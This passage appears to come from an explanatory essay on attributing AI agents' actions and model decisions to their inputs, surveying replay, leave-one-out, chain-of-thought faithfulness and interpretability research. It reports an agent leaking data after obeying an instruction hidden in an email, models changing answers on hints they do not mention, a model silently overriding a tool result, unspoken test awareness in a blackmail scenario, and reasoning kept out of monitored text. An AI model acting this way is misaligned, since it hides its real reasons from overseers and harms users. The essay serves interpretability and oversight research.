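Liu and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history, not the acting model's internal computation. For example, the ZIP code came from the order at step 12, but the agent may have copied it from step 17 when it wrote the new address. Step 12 is the right answer for an auditor who wants to know where the data originated, but step 17 may be the right answer for someone who wants to know which text the model relied on.

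A further experiment supports this reading. For questions about Qwen3.5-9B's actions, attribution could use Qwen itself instead of a stand-in model. Two Granite models still ranked the right sources higher than Qwen did, even though they chose the same actions as Qwen much less often than Qwen itself did. We would expect Qwen's own gradients to have an advantage if the benchmark measured what Qwen had relied on. But the reference answers come from reading the transcript, so a good score shows that a method can find the text that justifies an action. That may be enough for an auditor checking whether an agent had grounds for cancelling a booking.

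### Replaying the history step by step

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the acting model's own probabilities to score the steps in the agent's history, then the sentences within the important steps. The method is meant to explain questionable actions as well as outright failures. In the paper's motivating example, a customer asks about a late delivery and the agent immediately issues a refund. Nothing has technically failed, but the agent's memory records high ratings after earlier refunds.

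To score the steps, the method replays the history from the beginning and records how much each new step $C_i$ raises the log-probability of the final action $a$:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

For the cancelled flight, the numbers might look like this:

| History so far ends with | Log-probability of the cancellation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's policy | −14 | – |
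| The user's request to cancel a booking | −6 | 8 |
| The assistant's request for confirmation | −4 | 2 |
| The user's "yes" | −1 | 3 |

The gains add up to the total change of 13, as completeness requires. Each gain measures a step's contribution in only one of the many orders that a Shapley value averages over. If a history gives the payment deadline twice, the first copy gets all the credit, and if an answer needs two premises, the second premise gets all of it. The agent chose the action only once, with the whole history in its input, even though it received the information in this order. The first step gets no gain because there is no earlier step to compare it with. In many agents, that step is the system prompt, which contains the policy.

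The method then takes each high-scoring step and adds two numbers for every sentence $s$ in it. "Drop" is how far the log-probability of the action falls when $s$ is missing from the history up to that step. "Hold" is the log-probability given $s$ alone minus the log-probability given that whole history. The whole history appears in both with opposite signs and cancels out, which leaves

$$\log p(a \mid s \text{ alone}) - \log p(a \mid \text{history up to that step without } s)$$

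Keeping one sentence and removing the rest handles redundancy better than leave-one-out does. Suppose the target is 1 when the model has enough information and 0 when it doesn't, and the context contains two copies of the deadline and one irrelevant sentence. Each copy scores $1 - 1 = 0$ and the irrelevant sentence scores $0 - 1 = -1$, whereas leave-one-out gives all three sentences 0. However, a single sentence without the surrounding conversation is a very unusual input for the model.

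Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight histories that they designed and generated with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, a financial assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair. The highest-scoring step was an earlier message in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice and bought an expensive laptop. The highest-scoring sentence in that message was about the laptop helping the user earn $800. In another history, an agent leaked private data after reading an email, and the method picked out the instruction hidden in the email.

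For the numerical comparison, five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and only sentences that all five chose counted. The method's top sentence was among these 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out and for ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences. These percentages match 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases. Because people chose the sentences by reading, the comparison tests whether an explanation is plausible. It covered only the scoring of sentences within steps the method had already selected.

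Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, ran a much larger test of the replay. Their benchmark names one main cause for each action, and language models did much of the labelling. Over 1,349 histories, the replay ranked that cause first 36.9% of the time, with large differences between kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Replay ranked the main cause first |
|---|---|
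| Carrying out the user's task | 62.1% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 15.4% |

Leave-one-out found the main cause of only 37.2% of the actions that carried out the user's task, but about 60% of the unsafe actions in the two largest collections. Redundancy could explain its weakness on ordinary tasks. The agent's later steps often repeat the user's request, so deleting the request alone may change little. The replay credits the request before the repetitions appear. A developer investigating an unsafe action would have done better with leave-one-out, though it isn't clear why the replay did so much worse on those actions.

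Liu and colleagues also tested the replay in their comparison, but without the question as input. It ranked the right source first for 26% of the questions with one stand-in model, 6.5% with another and 0.1% with the third. Qian and colleagues' results on eight histories are therefore weak evidence of how well the replay finds the right step elsewhere.

All three benchmarks compare scores with someone's reading of the history. A more direct test of the refund explanation would be to delete the record of high ratings and run the agent again several times. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* describes CHIVE, a system that automates such edits. CHIVE looks for unexpected behaviour in language models and explains it by changing the prompt and observing the result. Agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted the outcomes of these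 edits no better than agents that only read the transcript.

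## Does attribution reveal the model's reasons?

Attribution can show that part of the input influenced a decision, but not what information the model used from it. Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects one. The attribution target is the logit of "reject" minus the logit of "approve", and the applicant's postcode gets the highest score of any token. A compliance officer can't tell from the scores whether the model discriminated, because a postcode carries information about local incomes, local fraud and residents' ethnicity, and its score doesn't show which of these the model used.

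### Four claims about one postcode

"The model rejected the application because of the postcode" can mean four different things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The postcode influenced the output | An attribution score from a method that does well on faithfulness tests |
| The decision would have been different without it | Running the model again with the postcode removed or replaced |
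| The model turned the postcode into an estimate of income | Reading and changing the model's internal activations |
| Low income was the model's reason | Evidence that this estimate led to the rejection, and that it works the same way in other applications |

A "reason" here is the consideration that led the model from the application to the decision, such as "this applicant probably earns too little to repay". The model doesn't have to be conscious to have a reason in this sense, but the consideration must affect its decision. If the model estimates the applicant's income and then doesn't use the estimate, the estimate isn't a reason for the decision.

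An input can also influence the logits without changing the decision. If the logit difference is 3 with the postcode and 1 without it, leave-one-out gives the postcode a score of 2, but the model rejects the application either way.

Now imagine three models in which this postcode adds 2 to the logit difference. One treats it as a sign of low income, another as a sign of fraud and another as a sign of ethnicity. If the three gave the same output for every possible input, then gradients, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values would give them identical scores. In practice, they would respond differently to some applications, so the officer could tell them apart by changing other details:

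| Test | Income | Fraud | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the postcode | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Add verified payslips, then mask the postcode | Near 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Add proof of identity, then mask the postcode | 2 | Near 0 | 2 |
| Swap in a postcode that differs only in its ethnic mix | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers are the expected changes in the logit difference. Real results would be messier because a model may use the postcode in all three ways at once, payslips may also reduce suspicion of fraud, and no two postcodes differ in only one respect. But input changes like these can still narrow down the reasons once someone has listed the candidates.

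For some purposes, it is enough to know that an input influences the decision. If the bank forbids any use of postcodes, the officer only has to show that changing the postcode changes the model's decisions, regardless of what the postcode stands for.

### What token scores leave out

The model learned the link between a postcode and low income in training, not from the application, so an attribution score on the postcode doesn't show that link. Attribution scores also don't show the default rules the model learned in training, because those rules don't come from any token in the prompt.

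Habits from training can also make a token seem to cause an output that it didn't cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examines why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, which seemed an obvious cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language. A token map might have shown other cues in the prompt, but it couldn't have shown those training examples.

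Token scores also leave out conclusions that the model never writes down. If a model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have identified Texas first or it may just associate Dallas with Austin. "Texas" can't receive a score in either case, because it isn't in the text.

Goals are harder still. In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number, but without the formula it always gave an odd one. Removing the formula therefore proves its influence. It doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the reward or had read the formula as an instruction that overruled the user's. (The result was also fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.)

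### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought looks like a statement of the model's reasons. Researchers test whether it is one by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this design to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

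Young repeated the Anthropic design with 12 open models and 498 questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to the one it points to.
4. In those cases, have Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
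|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Altogether, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in 3,115 of 10,276 cases, or 30%. Anyone who read only the reasoning in those cases would have missed the hint's influence, but removing the hint exposed it. Attribution is most useful for this kind of test, which applies leave-one-out to a whole passage.

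The test works because the model writes new reasoning each time. If we kept the old reasoning, attribution would give it much of the hint's credit, as happened with the numbers in the pens problem.

The exact rates are much less certain than the general finding. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models. With this procedure, the overall rate of acknowledgement was 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor's view, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on it. Many responses therefore probably mentioned the view without presenting it as the basis for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit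 hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

Some answers may also have switched by chance, since Young ran each prompt only once. With a sixth kind of hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, 186 answers switched. If chance produced a similar number for the earlier-conversation hint, it would account for over a quarter of those 650 cases. Reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate in those cases, and the true rate of acknowledgement would be higher than 35.5%. This correction would barely affect the more powerful hints.

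Rates varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not predict them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But users often see only the final answer. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of final answers; for GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

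These experiments establish that the hint changed the model's answer, but not why. The model may have deferred to the professor, or the professor's opinion may have led it to look for arguments for that answer and then rely on them.

### When the hint works through the reasoning

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They separate the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the prompt, $x_h$ the prompt with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model wrote for each, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

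$$\text{direct} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

averaged over many questions. For one question, the probabilities might be:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.50. The hint raises the probability by 0.70 in total, but leave-one-out with the final reasoning held fixed attributes only $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$ to the hint.

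Zaman and Srivastava measured these effects in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every model and dataset. With tags that gave away the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests that the reasoning had less influence on the answer. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written after seeing the tags made the hinted answer less likely.

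This is good evidence that reasoning can help cause an answer even when it leaves out an important influence. One weakness is that the automatic judge detected only 31% of the real mentions of hints, so some of the texts it marked as not mentioning a hint probably did.

Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and measured how often at least one of $k$ mentioned the hint. With the professor hint and 16 responses from Gemma-3-4B, at least one mentioned it close to 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model usually reasons with the hint but often leaves it out of a short account. But if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$, and a user who read one response would see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

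For the loan decision, an incomplete explanation could be as harmful as a false one. The postcode might lead the model to assess the applicant's income more critically and then write that the income looks unstable. That assessment would be a real cause of the rejection, but the explanation would omit the postcode's influence, which the compliance officer needs to know about.

### Cause or justification?

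A written step can justify an answer without having caused it. Someone who knows from memory that 4 + 7 is 11 can still write out the working if a teacher asks. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-20B uses its written steps when it adds two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the reasoning contains the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed one number, for example the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the model continued with 641 or the original 541.

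The model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average across five such steps and 256 sums. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. The researchers conclude that the reasoning text partly causes the answer and partly justifies it.

The model's next words support the idea that it had another route to the answer. In 60 continuations that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model openly corrected the error in 73% and invented a step that led back to the right total in another 10%. After an error in 252 + 175, for instance, it wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which gives the correct 427.

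They then found that the test had changed how the model worked. They recorded the model's attention patterns on unaltered sums and forced it to use them on the altered ones. For the step with 611, the share of answers that followed the altered number rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. The share was only 14.7% when they imposed patterns from other altered sums, so forcing the attention was not enough to cause the rise. Apparently, the model normally relies on the written number but shifts its attention elsewhere when the number looks wrong.

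An experiment in the appendix suggests that this happens because the number 511 appears twice in the reasoning, first as a result and then as the start of the next step.

| Number changed | Next result followed the change |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

The two copies are redundant, much like the inputs of the OR function. Changing one copy made the text contradict itself, and the model usually relied on something else, probably the original question. When both copies agreed, it followed them every time. The 39.3% average therefore probably understates how much the model relies on its reasoning in normal use.

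The sums were easy enough for the model to do without written steps, so the results may not carry over to harder problems. But the lesson about testing applies to the loan too. If the officer replaces the postcode but leaves the old town in the address, the model may react to the mismatch. A fair test would change every detail that must match the postcode.

### Looking inside the model

To find out how the model processed the postcode, the officer would need to look at the model's activations. An attribution graph applies attribution to features inside the model. Researchers first train a second network to rewrite the activations as combinations of features. They then use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output.

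Anthropic's 2025 post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* applied this to the Dallas question. The model activated features for Dallas being in Texas, then connected them to Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step it never wrote down. According to the post, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may come from the tool instead of the model.

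Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to explain a false report by Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, and they outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. So the model had worked out an answer before it called the tool. A token map could give the arithmetic problem a high score, but that score wouldn't show when the model had solved it.

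Their main method, the natural-language autoencoder, describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives an activation vector $h$ in place of a token's embedding and writes a short description.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector, producing $\hat{h}$.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$.

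The second copy isn't given the vector, so the description has to contain the information needed to reconstruct it. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers used these descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests as tests. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged it if any of the 50 descriptions indicated a test. In one scenario, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but chose not to. It never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation was artificial, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

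The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 sets of tests. On seven of those 10, no response mentioned being in a test. It flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. Token attribution can't reveal what the method found on those seven sets, because it needs an output to explain and the model wrote nothing there about being tested.

No one can check these descriptions against what the model represented, so the researchers checked whether the rate of flags moved in the expected direction. It rose when they pushed the activations towards a pattern associated with testing and fell when they pushed them away from it. It never rose when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This makes the method credible for comparing situations, but the percentages mean little. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer responses than the number that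 openly mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

Individual descriptions are also unreliable. They often contain false details about the text the model was reading, such as a source that the text never mentioned. The copy that writes them is a language model, so it could add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers trust general themes more than specific details, especially themes that recur over several tokens, and they confirm important findings by other means. For example, they edit a description, turn it back into a vector and use the difference to change the model's activations. In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" this way made the model much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. This is evidence that the model's representation of the reward helped cause its choice.

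The officer could try something similar with the loan. Zaman and Srivastava cite work showing that directions in a model's activations can represent demographic attributes and affect its predictions. If removing the direction for ethnicity made the postcode's effect disappear, but removing the one for income didn't, this would be good evidence that ethnicity was the reason. The result would be less clear if the two directions overlapped, or if other parts of the model made up for the one removed.

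### Reasoning that models no longer write down

These internal methods are becoming more important because models can do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

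Attribution to the prompt may look clearer when the model writes less reasoning, because less of the credit goes to that reasoning. But the text would then leave out the steps between the prompt and the answer. For example, a model might read the loan application and write only "reject". Changing the postcode would still reveal its influence, but there would be no written steps to compare with the result.

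Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved from trying to explain whole networks towards monitoring for bad behaviour that models don't put into words. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move towards practical problems, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One recent tool, the J++ lens, uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the lens finds the unwritten intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, though they present this as an early result.
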